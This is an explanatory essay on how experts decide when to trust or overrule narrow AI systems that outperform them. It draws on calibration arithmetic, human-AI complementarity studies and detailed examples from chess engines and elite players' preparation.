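# How experts calibrate trust in narrow AI systems that outperform them

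## What it means to trust a system that is better than you

Experts in several fields now work with AI systems that outperform them at a central part of their own job. Chess and Go programs beat every human player. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that biologists used to spend months or years working out in the laboratory. Hurricane forecasters consult AI models whose predicted storm tracks are, on average, more accurate than their own. These experts repeatedly have to decide whether to accept a system's output.

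A senior engineer can find and correct the mistakes in a trainee's calculation because she knows more than the trainee. If the trainee is the better engineer, a result that looks wrong to the senior may be a blunder, or it may be correct for reasons she cannot see, and she cannot tell which. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that when the Go program AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, a few of its moves greatly surprised the commentators, some of whom called them beautiful, and that players now study its games for ideas. A referee who could veto odd-looking moves would probably have made AlphaGo weaker. An expert can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong answer because it looks sensible.

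An expert's sense of whether an answer looks right is a poor test of a system that outperforms them. The expert needs other evidence, mainly the system's track record and some knowledge of the kinds of cases it gets wrong.

### Strong on average, weak in places

A narrow system is an AI system built for one kind of task, such as playing Go or predicting protein structures. It is superhuman on average if it does better than the best people across typical cases. It can still do worse than an amateur in some cases, as strong Go programs have done against opponents who knew one particular trick. A failure region is a recognisable kind of case in which a generally strong system is often wrong. It must be recognisable because an expert can't act on errors scattered at random. Overruling a system means acting on one's own judgment against its output.

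Game engines, the programs that play and analyse chess and Go, show how a machine can get far ahead of its users. An engine has an evaluation, which is a number for how good a position is for one side, and a search, which runs through possible moves and replies and applies the evaluation to the positions it reaches. Alan Turing proposed this design in 1952, according to Plaat, and Deep Blue used it to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Later programs learned the evaluation by playing against themselves, which is called self-play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how this works in AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo. A neural network starts with random settings. For any position it outputs an estimate of the result and a set of promising moves, and a search uses both to find better moves than the network would pick alone. The program plays games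 against itself in this way, and training then shifts the network's outputs towards the moves played and the results reached. As the network improves, so do the games it learns from. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours of training. The training uses no human games, and nothing in it pushes the program towards reasons that a person could follow.

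### Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust

Some systems give a numerical confidence score with their answers. AlphaFold, for example, scores each amino acid in a predicted protein structure from 0 to 100. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. For example, if a system is calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. One can check this by grouping many past answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group turned out to be correct.

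| Stated confidence | Observed accuracy, calibrated system | Observed accuracy, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 55% |
| 80% | 79% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 86% |

The overconfident system is less of a problem for a user who has seen the table, because higher scores still go with better answers and the user can learn to read "90%" as "about three in four". A system can also be perfectly calibrated and still give scores that don't help anyone find its wrong answers. This happens if it puts 95% on every answer and is right 95% of the time.

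In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and language models to 3,957 questions on which both often err, then tried to use confidence scores to decide whose answer to take. Better-calibrated scores did not necessarily identify more errors. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rules averaged 0.3 percentage points below simply using whichever source was better.

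Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what people do. The trust people report on a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing their behavior, since they may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

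### When the expert and the system disagree

Suppose a system is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and an expert is right in 80%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning the expert is equally likely to err whether the system is right or wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right when they disagree. Only the system is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of all cases, and only the expert is right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. They therefore disagree in 0.23 of cases, and the expert should defer in these because the system is right in 0.19/0.23, or about 83%, of them.

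Now suppose the expert recognises a type of case where the system is right only 60% of the time, while the expert is still right in 80%. Only the expert is right in 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 of such cases, and only the system is right in 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. When they disagree, the expert is right 0.32/0.44 of the time, or about 73%, so overruling the system improves accuracy.

| Per 1,000 cases | Usual run (system 95%, expert 80%) | Failure region (system 60%, expert 80%) |
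|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 480 |
| Only the system right | 190 | 120 |
| Only the expert right | 40 | 320 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Expert right when they disagree | 17% | 73% |

The expert has the same skill and the same hunch in both columns. The hunch is worth following in one and dropping in the other only because the expert knows different things about the system.

Knowing where the system fails improves the expert's accuracy only if they have the border of the failure region roughly right. Suppose the region makes up a tenth of all cases, and the system is right 95% of the time overall and about 99% of the time outside the region. An expert who always defers gets 95%, and one who always insists on their own judgment gets 80%. One who defers outside the region and insists inside it gets 97%, which removes two-fifths of the system's errors. But if the expert draws the region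 twice as large as it is, and so insists on another tenth of cases where they should defer, accuracy falls back to 95%.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version. When the AI is more accurate than the human and the final decision always follows any answer they share, the pair outperforms both members if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the human overrules it. The paper connects this to what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases, in which a person has a fact that the formula lacks. For example, a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, until the week he breaks his leg. The human has to identify real exceptions like this more often than false ones.

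In the clinical data they examined, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of seven studies, and in all four the clinicians' overruling failed this test. In one, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own view against the AI's 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases. Clinician and AI together were more accurate than either alone only in the three studies where the clinicians were more accurate to begin with. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's habit of correcting it. That may be so, but seven studies, five of them with a simulated AI, cannot rule out the simpler explanation that a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch.

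Laypeople do no better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of the cases shown. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of cases, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on the display, while always following the AI would have given 75%.

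People who form their own view first seem more likely to rely on advice too little than too much. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that, across ten datasets, people who had already answered accepted only 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them. They rejected 80% of the incorrect advice, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their original answers. Professional experience does not prevent this. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier work in which professional forecasters discounted algorithms more than laypeople did, which made them less accurate, and in which experienced radiologists tended to ignore correct advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

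### When both make the same mistakes

Independence was a convenience, and it is rarely true. A blurred scan is hard for the doctor and for the program.

If the system is still right 95% of the time and the expert 80%, but both are wrong together in 3% of cases instead of the 1% expected under independence, they disagree less often, in 19% of cases, and the system is right in 17/19 of those, or 89%. At the extreme, where the expert errs on every case the system gets wrong, the expert is never right when the two disagree. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. A shared answer is right 98.7% of the time under independence, 96.3% with the 3% overlap, and 94.1% at the extreme. That last figure is slightly below the system's accuracy on its own, so the expert's agreement adds no assurance in that case.

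Experts also have less reason to overrule the system in a failure region if the cases there are hard for them too. In the example, the expert's accuracy stayed at 80% in that region. If it fell to 55%, the system's 60% would still be better. Experts therefore need to know both the system's accuracy in a failure region and their own, and it is easy to learn the system's and assume their own.

People and language models tend to get the same questions wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and a language model on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of questions, but both were wrong on 22%. Two different language models overlapped even more with each other, so a second AI was a worse check than a person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds the same positive correlation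 between people's and language models' errors in forecasting, and prompting the model differently mostly failed to remove it.

Consulting the system may make experts more likely to share its errors. On questions the model got wrong, unaided panels in the Shi study answered 36.7% correctly, while panels that had seen a model's candidate answers answered 20.6% correctly. The study does not present this comparison as proof that seeing the answers caused the difference, but it fits the common advice to write down one's own answer before looking at the system's.

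People also tend to treat overlapping opinions as independent, which economists call correlation neglect. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two partial assessments of a car, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications, both produced by the same language model. By design, whether the two agreed was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Participants who saw them agree still followed the advice more, and their rate of catching its errors fell from 37.5% to 25%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the range of AI ability at which an assisted person outperforms both the AI and the unassisted person. In the model, that range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's, and disappears when the overlap is large enough.

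### Appropriate reliance, and how anyone acquires it

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery. They distinguish trust, the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, from reliance, a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. They give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

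Lee and See argue that trust should have resolution and specificity as well as a correct overall level. Trust has resolution when real differences in capability produce matching differences in trust. It has specificity when it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole. The expert in the worked example needed specificity, and there is some evidence that people are capable of it. In experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant one, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", partly by showing how past performance depended on the situation.

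That assumes somebody has found out where the machine fails. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) asks a related question, when to trust a professional's intuition, and its answer carries over fairly well. Daniel Kahneman had shown that expert intuition is often flawed, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was excellent. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and that the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, but people who forecast politics years ahead meet neither, and experience mostly makes these forecasters overconfident. An expert's confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is sound, because skilled and baseless intuitions feel the same to the person who has them.

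A sense for when a machine is wrong is an intuition, and like other intuitions it presumably develops only if the failures follow some pattern and the user soon finds out who was right. A chess player who doubts an engine's move can play out the line and often find out within minutes. A doctor who overrules a program's reading of a scan may not find out for years, if ever.

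## Chess: what an engine's evaluation number means

A player who analyses a game with Stockfish sees a number such as +0.30 beside the board. Positive numbers favour White and negative ones favour Black. To get the number, the engine scores the positions at the end of its search and carries those scores back to the current position, choosing the best option for each side along the way.

Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to positions scored +0.90 and +0.10. After the second, they lead to +0.40 and +0.30. Black would choose the lower score each time, so the first move is worth +0.10 and the second +0.30. White should play the second, and the display shows +0.30. The number is therefore the score of a later position, which the game may never reach.

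### From pawns to winning chances

Engине scores used to be measured in pawns. A score of +1.00 meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn, and players still call a hundredth of a point a centipawn. This suited programs with handwritten evaluations built around material. After Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, the score no longer had a fixed relation to pawns. The developers measured how high it had to be for Stockfish to win half its games against itself. They reported 1.13 for June 2020 and 1.67 for July 2022 in a note in Next Chess Move's log of development versions (*Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, 2022).

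The developers then tied the number to results. Since version 15.1, as Stockfish's release announcement explains, +1.00 means that the engine has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Nearly all the other games are draws. A simple curve gives the approximate chance of winning at an evaluation of x:

win probability = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − x) / 0.2))

The 0.2 sets how steeply the chance rises. Replacing x with −x gives the chance of losing, and draws make up the rest.

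| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score (draw = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 8% | 92% | under 0.1% | 54% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% | 75% |
| +1.50 | 92% | 8% | under 0.01% | 96% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 99.7% |

A rise from +0.50 to +1.50 turns a probable draw into a probable win, while a rise from +3 to +4 barely changes the likely result. Three years after the change, feistyram (2025) called the new scale "quite confusing" in the forum thread *Stockfish evaluation* and asked which engines still counted in centipawns. Another user had memorised the expected scores at +1 and +2, which is probably enough for most purposes.

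The developers have to refit the curve as the engine changes. For the refit of 1 September 2026, they used about 109 million positions from 2.05 million games between recent versions of Stockfish. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), the constant that converts the engine's internal score into the displayed one fell from 385 to 304, so a position that used to show +0.78 now shows about +1.00. The refit changed only the displayed score, so the engine plays the same moves as before.

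The refit before that, in *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026), had moved the constant only from 377 to 385. A new network, which the developers added on 19 August according to *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), probably caused the larger jump. The games in the September refit start on the same day. For about two weeks, then, until the developers compared it with results again, the evaluation was badly calibrated. The development version was showing +0.78 in positions from which it won about half its games, although the curve gives only a 25% chance of winning at +0.78.

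The curve also depends on how much material is left, and an advantage is harder to convert when few pieces remain. Material is the total value of both sides' pieces, counting 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so a full board has 78 points (*Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer*). The constant of 304 applies at 58 points. Under the September formula, the internal score that means a 50% chance of winning at 58 points means about a 57% chance on a full board and about 35% with 17 points left.

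The percentages also depend on thinking time. An earlier refit, described in Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, used only games in which each side had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move. According to Stockfish's documentation, faster games produce fewer draws, and even a negative evaluation could end in a win against a weak opponent. The percentages are forecasts for Stockfish playing an equal opponent at roughly the speed used in the refit, and are much less informative about a five-hour game between two people.

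### Why 0.00 can be hard to play

An evaluation of 0.00 means that two copies of Stockfish would almost certainly draw, but the position may still be harder for one side to play. That side may have to find the only saving move several times in a row while its opponent has many safe moves. An engine finds such moves easily, so its score doesn't reflect the danger to a human player.

In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) looked for this effect in games on the chess site Lichess. Park compared White's results with what the players' ratings predicted in 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 0.10 of zero. Players had reached these positions 16.1 million times in one month. The typical deviation was about two percentage points. But 71 positions favoured the same side by at least five points in two groups of games that had no player accounts in common, and four of them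 did so by more than ten. The pattern recurred eight months later. In the positions with large deviations, players on the worse-scoring side spent 4.2 seconds on their move, compared with 2.5 seconds for players on the better-scoring side, after adjustment for the type of game.

The longer thinking times suggest that one side has the harder task, but the study can't establish this because people who choose an opening may know it better than their opponents. For most of these positions, 0.00 is also a fair description of average human results over thousands of games. It is a worse guide to a single game in a sharp position, and grandmasters sometimes aim for such positions.

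A position whose correct evaluation is 0.00 may have only one move that draws. In a famous endgame from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov, playing Black, lost to Anatoly Karpov from such a position. He could have drawn only by putting his bishop on the corner square h1. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish this convincingly, according to Lichess' *Op1*.

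### What separate estimates for win, draw and loss add

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, used to estimate only the expected score. An expected score of 50% could mean a certain draw or a game that each side was equally likely to win. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* illustrates the difference with games from the 17th season of TCEC, a championship for chess engines. In game 53 of the final, Stockfish showed 0.0 for every move from the 22nd onwards. Leela's estimated probability of a draw stayed below 50% until move 50, with solid winning chances for both sides. In game 71, by contrast, Leela rated a draw as by far the most likely result from early on. A player looking only at Stockfish's number in game 53 would have seen no sign of a complicated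 struggle. Both games ended in draws, however, so game 53 is no evidence that Leela's estimates were better calibrated.

Stockfish can display win, draw and loss percentages, but it calculates them from its evaluation and the material count. Two positions with the same evaluation and material get the same percentages, even if they are very different to play. Leela's network estimates all three percentages from the position itself. But the network was trained on games between engines, so its estimates are at best an indirect guide to what a person will find difficult.

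### Checking engines against exact answers

With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. An engine's evaluation of "+0.50" reflects uncertainty about which of these results is correct. For positions with few pieces, the correct result can be known for certain.

An endgame tablebase is a complete list of positions with their exact results. Its makers start from checkmates and work backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. All remaining positions are draws. Complete tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, or about 420 trillion positions. Eight-piece positions are nearly a hundred times as numerous, and Lichess does not expect a full set soon. In 2026 it put a partial set online,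 mainly of positions where a white and a black pawn block each other on the same file. These make up 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games.

The 2016 paper *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* uses tablebases to measure people's mistakes, and notes that engines, unlike tablebases, mostly come with no absolute guarantee on their moves. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to test the engine Leela on endings with three and four pieces, counting a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. In endings with a king and pawn on each side, the network alone made 20,884 mistakes in 4.7 million positions. With a search of 400 steps, it made 423, or about one in 11,000. In one won position, Leela still preferred a drawing move until the search had run for about 12,000 steps.

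Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) found in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* that, without search, Stockfish and Leela both made mistakes in between 1% and 2% of simple endings. The figures for Stockfish are less informative because the researchers limited its strength to a rating of 2850. At full strength, it seems to need little help in endings. In a test of 50,000 fast games, reported in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), access to six-piece tablebases improved Stockfish's rating by about one point, within the margin of error.

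Most positions that players care about have far more than seven pieces, and in those a user can only check the engine's scores for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares an engine's scores for equivalent positions, such as mirror images, which should receive the same score. Leela sometimes gave such positions clearly different scores, so at least one score in each of those pairs must be wrong. Matching scores prove little, since both can be wrong in the same way.

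### The search horizon and fortresses

An engine's search stops at a limit that players call the horizon, and anything decisive beyond it can affect the evaluation only if the network detects signs of it in the positions the search reaches. The displayed "depth" overstates how much the engine has examined. A depth of 50 means that the main lines run to about 50 half-moves (a half-move is a move by one side), but Stockfish reaches that depth by discarding most alternatives early. According to Stockfish's documentation, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per position at that depth, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. It can therefore miss a short checkmate that a slower, exhaustive search would find.

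Delaying moves make forced checkmates harder for engines to find. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a position in which White can force checkmate but Black has many ways to postpone it. A person can see that none of these delays prevents mate, but most engines struggle because they have to calculate each one. The usual remedy is to let the engine run longer.

More time helps much less against a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break despite its extra material. A simple one has White's king on g5, a bishop on e4 and a pawn on h5 against a lone black king on h8. White is a bishop and a pawn ahead, which is normally an easy win. But the pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square, and the bishop moves only on light squares, so it can't drive Black's king out of the corner and the game is a draw.

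Tablebases immediately show that the position is a draw. With more pieces on the board, an engine may find that White keeps the extra material in every line and report a large advantage. To prove the draw by calculation, it may have to search 100 half-moves ahead, to the point where the game ends because each player has made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela had a lost position but built a fortress. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated the position as +7 in its favor. For more than 100 moves, its evaluation stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%. The game ended in a draw. The paper's largest network, of the type Leela uses, put the chance of a draw at 76% and picked the only move that held it. Monroe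 and Chalmers chose this game to demonstrate their networks' strength, so it isn't evidence of how often Stockfish makes such errors, but it shows that they can persist after a search of billions of positions.

Engine evaluations can still be wrong in fortresses, but a player can learn to recognise these positions. The warning signs are blocked pawns, a large advantage and no obvious way to make progress. The player can then try the engine's recommended moves for the stronger side. If the pieces shuffle back and forth while the score stays high, the advantage may be worthless.

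The region has probably shrunk since that game. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, adjusts its evaluations using patterns found during the search. According to its release announcement, which gives no figure, it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". Version 19 has a new network and gained up to 44 rating points, but its announcement contains no specific claim about fortresses.

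Consulting a second engine with different weaknesses would have exposed the error in the tournament game. That check may be becoming less useful. Stockfish's developers trained version 18's networks on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for version 19 they had a strong Leela network rescore all the training positions. This has presumably made Stockfish better at judging the positions that Leela evaluates well, but it also makes the two engines more likely to share mistakes.

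## Chess: how elite players use engines and when they overrule them

Tournament rules forbid players to consult an engine during a game, so elite players use engines to prepare beforehand and rely on memory and their own calculation once play starts. They and their assistants, called seconds, run engines on the openings they expect and store the results in files, which the players memorise. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) explains that contenders for the world title prepare a vast number of lines, most of which never come up, and that they also have to understand why the moves in the file are good.

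Elite players routinely accept an engine's evaluation but choose a different move because it is easier to play or will surprise the opponent. They seldom dispute the evaluation itself. The best evidence on whether disputing it works comes from correspondence chess, where players may use engines during the game.

### Choosing the engine's sixth move

Everybody's engine recommends much the same moves, so an opponent has probably studied the top recommendation. According to Durarbayli and Bajarani's *Game of the Week XVII*, Fabiano Caruana, who played for the world title in 2018, looks further down the list. If he analyses the engine's fifth or sixth choice deeply, his opponent will at least lose time on it and may go wrong. The chess writer Peter Doggers described this as a general shift when he spoke to Bloomberg, TechSpot reports. About five years earlier, he said, players had given up on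 getting a clear advantage from the opening, and now they look for strange moves in positions that the computer rates as equal.

In *The search for less than perfection*, Speelman (2024) gives an example from that year's Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, playing White against Ian Nepomniachtchi, put a rook on b3 on move 18. Speelman, a grandmaster, ran Stockfish on the position for a minute. It ranked the move sixth, at −0.07, compared with +0.11 for its first choice. On Stockfish's winning-chance curve, that difference lowers White's expected score by about 0.6 percentage points between equal engines.

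In exchange, Praggnanandhaa got a position that his opponent had not analysed. Nepomniachtchi, who Speelman thinks had been guided too much by the software, spent 40 minutes on a single reply. He defended well but eventually made a mistake. By then Praggnanandhaa was also past what he had analysed or could remember, and he missed a very difficult win.

Hikaru Nakamura did better with the same approach against Sergey Karjakin in 2015. On move 15 he pushed a pawn to e4. Engines evaluated the resulting position as exactly 0.00 because the main lines all end in perpetual check, an endless series of checks that makes the game a draw. Nakamura knew from his preparation that he risked nothing. Karjakin had to work out the complications at the board, and he immediately made a losing mistake.

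Praggnanandhaa and Nakamura both needed the engine's evaluation to be right, because otherwise the surprise might have been a blunder. They added their own knowledge of what their opponents had probably studied and what a person would find hard to solve with the clock running. The engine doesn't take either into account, so this knowledge is like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

The approach only works as long as the player understands the position. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson speaks of "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top move. According to TechSpot, a player who does this looks strong until the opponent departs from the prepared moves, and can then lose without knowing why. Speelman (2025) has the same worry in *Hand versus chip* and advises players to direct the machine rather than let it sweep them along. Knowing that an opponent's move "should" lose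 may be little help if the player never looked at it.

### Surprises in two title matches

Gukesh Dommaraju of India won the world championship in 2024, at age 18, by beating Ding Liren. His head trainer for the match, Grzegorz Gajewski, says in Chessify's *How Gajewski Guided Gukesh to World Champion* that the team surprised Ding in almost every game, though the surprises did not always work out. The team also tried to prolong the games to tire Ding out (Ninan 2024, *Winning ploy*). In the fourteenth game, Gukesh played on in a position that everyone expected to end in a draw (ChessBase, *Grzegorz Gajewski shares insights on Gukesh's World Championship victory*). Ding then blundered by offering to exchange rooks, and lost the title. An engine would have been right to evaluate the position as a draw, but Gukesh was betting that Ding would make a mistake.

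Players also remember the engine's evaluations. *Gukesh* (2024), from the international chess federation FIDE, quotes one of the players after an earlier game in that match. He said he had been content with a draw, but then remembered his second telling him that the opening was "0.2 according to the computer", so he might have missed some chances. On Stockfish's current scale, two equal engines would draw about 98% of games from a position at +0.20.

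In November 2026 Gukesh began defending his title in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. After nine of the fourteen games, Sindarov leads by two points. In April his coach, Roman Vidonyak, told Shah in *Coach Roman Vidonyak* (2026) that he would keep everything they needed for the match secret. ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026) reports that Nodirbek Abdusattorov, another leading Uzbek player, is among those helping Sindarov.

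Before the 2026 Candidates Tournament, Sindarov planned to play "interesting openings" that would surprise his opponents, and he left the work on them to his team, as he explains in *Sindarov On The Candidates* (2026). After winning, he said in FIDE's *Javokhir Sindarov* (2026) that he did little new work during the event and mainly refreshed his files. He also said his team had been lucky to guess Caruana's and Nakamura's openings correctly.

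The sixth game in Geneva looks like a product of this method. Sindarov, playing Black, chose the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, which some consider inferior at the highest level and which had not appeared in a title match for almost 70 years, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026). On move 13 he gave up a rook for a less valuable piece, although he had a safer alternative. The sacrifice was sound, but it did not win by force, which is why Shahade finds it impressive in *The Masterpiece and the Mistake* (2026). Sindarov later miscalculated and let Gukesh equalise. But Gukesh, short of time and with his king under attack, made two serious mistakes and resigned on move 25.

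A single win is weak evidence that risky openings pay off. In the ninth game, Gukesh chose a provocative defence, the Modern, because he needed winning chances with Black. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) calls the game the most error-ridden of the match so far. Gukesh drew only because Sindarov missed several opportunities to win.

An advantage shown by the engine isn't much use if the player can't convert it into a win. Against Sindarov in January 2026, Gukesh gave up his queen on move 39 and then had a winning position for 25 moves, according to the engine, but the game ended in a draw (Plysight, *Sindarov v Gukesh, by the numbers*, 2026).

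### Training without the engine

Gukesh spent his formative years without engines. His coach from 2017, the grandmaster Vishnu Prasanna, asked him not to analyse with them, and Gukesh agreed, although Open Magazine's *D Gukesh* describes him as impatient to improve. In 2019, aged 12 years and 7 months, he became the second-youngest grandmaster in history at the time.

Prasanna called the ban an experiment and said that no other pupil had accepted it. He had been an "engine addict" as a player and believed that overuse had harmed his play. His views changed in 2017, when he helped his friend Adhiban Baskaran at an elite tournament in Wijk aan Zee. Adhiban finished near the top with openings that Prasanna considered terrible, including the King's Gambit, and Prasanna concluded that he had been missing something about how players get results.

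In ChessMood's *Deep Thoughts on Chess Improvement by Gukesh's coach GM Vishnu Prasanna* (2022), Prasanna argued that an engine supplies answers, but players improve by asking questions, such as why they can't find a move after years of study. Working without an engine, he said, Gukesh learned how he thinks and which positions suit him, and became good at saving bad positions and provoking opponents. Prasanna advised players to avoid engines until they are rated about 2200, roughly the strength of a master, and considered engines harmful to anyone who doesn't know why a move is a mistake.

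This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's argument that people develop sound intuition through quick, clear feedback. An engine gives almost immediate feedback, but it shows only that a move was bad and what would have been better, not why. A beginner who just notes the correction has practised nothing that will help in the next position. A strong player can usually work out the reason from the engine's line, which would explain why Prasanna set a rating threshold instead of rejecting engines altogether.

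Gukesh did eventually use engines. By the time of the 2024 match, he had a team of seconds under Gajewski, whom Vidonyak describes as an opening trainer. Gukesh said he enjoyed the kind of computer preparation that had worn out Magnus Carlsen, the previous champion. FIDE's *Gukesh Dommaraju* counts him among the "computer generation" that learned with engines instead of books, but Prasanna's first-hand account contradicts this.

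Sindarov adopted a similar regime later, when he was already a strong grandmaster. Since January 2025 he has attended nine of Vidonyak's training camps, each lasting 10 to 14 days, where he spends eight hours a day at a board with no engine in the room. Vidonyak divides a grandmaster's ability into 17 skills, including endurance and defence, and has created about 40,000 positions for practising them. He picks positions for each student by hand, but he says engines have helped him a lot, because only an exceptionally strong player could make such precise exercises without one.

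Both players in the Geneva match have trained their judgment without engines but used engines to prepare their openings. That isn't evidence that separating the two made them champions, because Gukesh was only one very gifted pupil, and nobody knows how he would have developed with an engine.

### Have engines made the best players better?

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) looked for the effect of engines in more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players. Researchers can grade such decisions by comparing each move with the choice of a much stronger engine. The study concentrated on the late 1990s, when strong engines became available on home computers and the internet gave everyone access to game records, and the late 2010s, when neural-network engines arrived.

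The quality of elite players' decisions mostly rose steadily over four decades, whatever the players' age. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s. Neural-network engines have had no significant effect on the best players so far. The paper's introduction describes marked improvement both in the late 1990s and after neural-network engines arrived, but its abstract reports no such improvement in the later period.

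The effect may be small because the best players already choose good moves most of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. Bilalić and colleagues give this explanation and cite an earlier finding that ordinary West German players, who had access to chess computers in the 1980s, improved more than Soviet players, who did not. Another possible reason is that engines help both sides. If a player's opponents use them to find nastier surprises, the player faces harder decisions and may make as many mistakes as before despite knowing more.

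Comparing players' moves with the engine's first choice may also miss some of the benefit of engines. This comparison counts Praggnanandhaa's rook move as a small error, although he chose it to make the game harder for his opponent. Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Such a change can win games without bringing a player's moves closer to the engine's.

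A small experiment suggests that grandmasters can learn new ideas from a neural network. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines it chose from the weaker lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions built on the same patterns.

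All four grandmasters matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the final round than in the first, although they had been shown only moves, with no explanation in words. But with four participants and no comparison group, the experiment can't show whether they learned a concept or got used to the kind of position. It also did not test whether they won more games afterwards.

### When a player thinks the evaluation is wrong

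Grandmasters rarely claim to evaluate a position better than an engine. Speelman writes that when a machine rates a position as good, it is "no doubt perfectly correct". When he follows games online, he often runs the engine for about a second to get an evaluation, then turns it off so he can try to work out the reason himself.

The engine sometimes refutes his own ideas. While watching Wesley So beat Gukesh at the Sinquefield Cup in 2025, he thought of a counterattack for Black that seemed extremely natural, in which Black lets White's bishop capture in the corner and brings the queen close to White's king. The engine almost instantly found a brilliant reply that gave White a significant advantage. A grandmaster who tests such ideas every day soon learns that the engine is rarely the one that missed something.

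Engines are sometimes wrong, for example when they mistake a fortress for a win. But Campagner and colleagues proved that disputing an engine's evaluations as a general policy helps only if the engine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the player disagrees with it. Twenty years ago, human-computer teams could still meet that condition.

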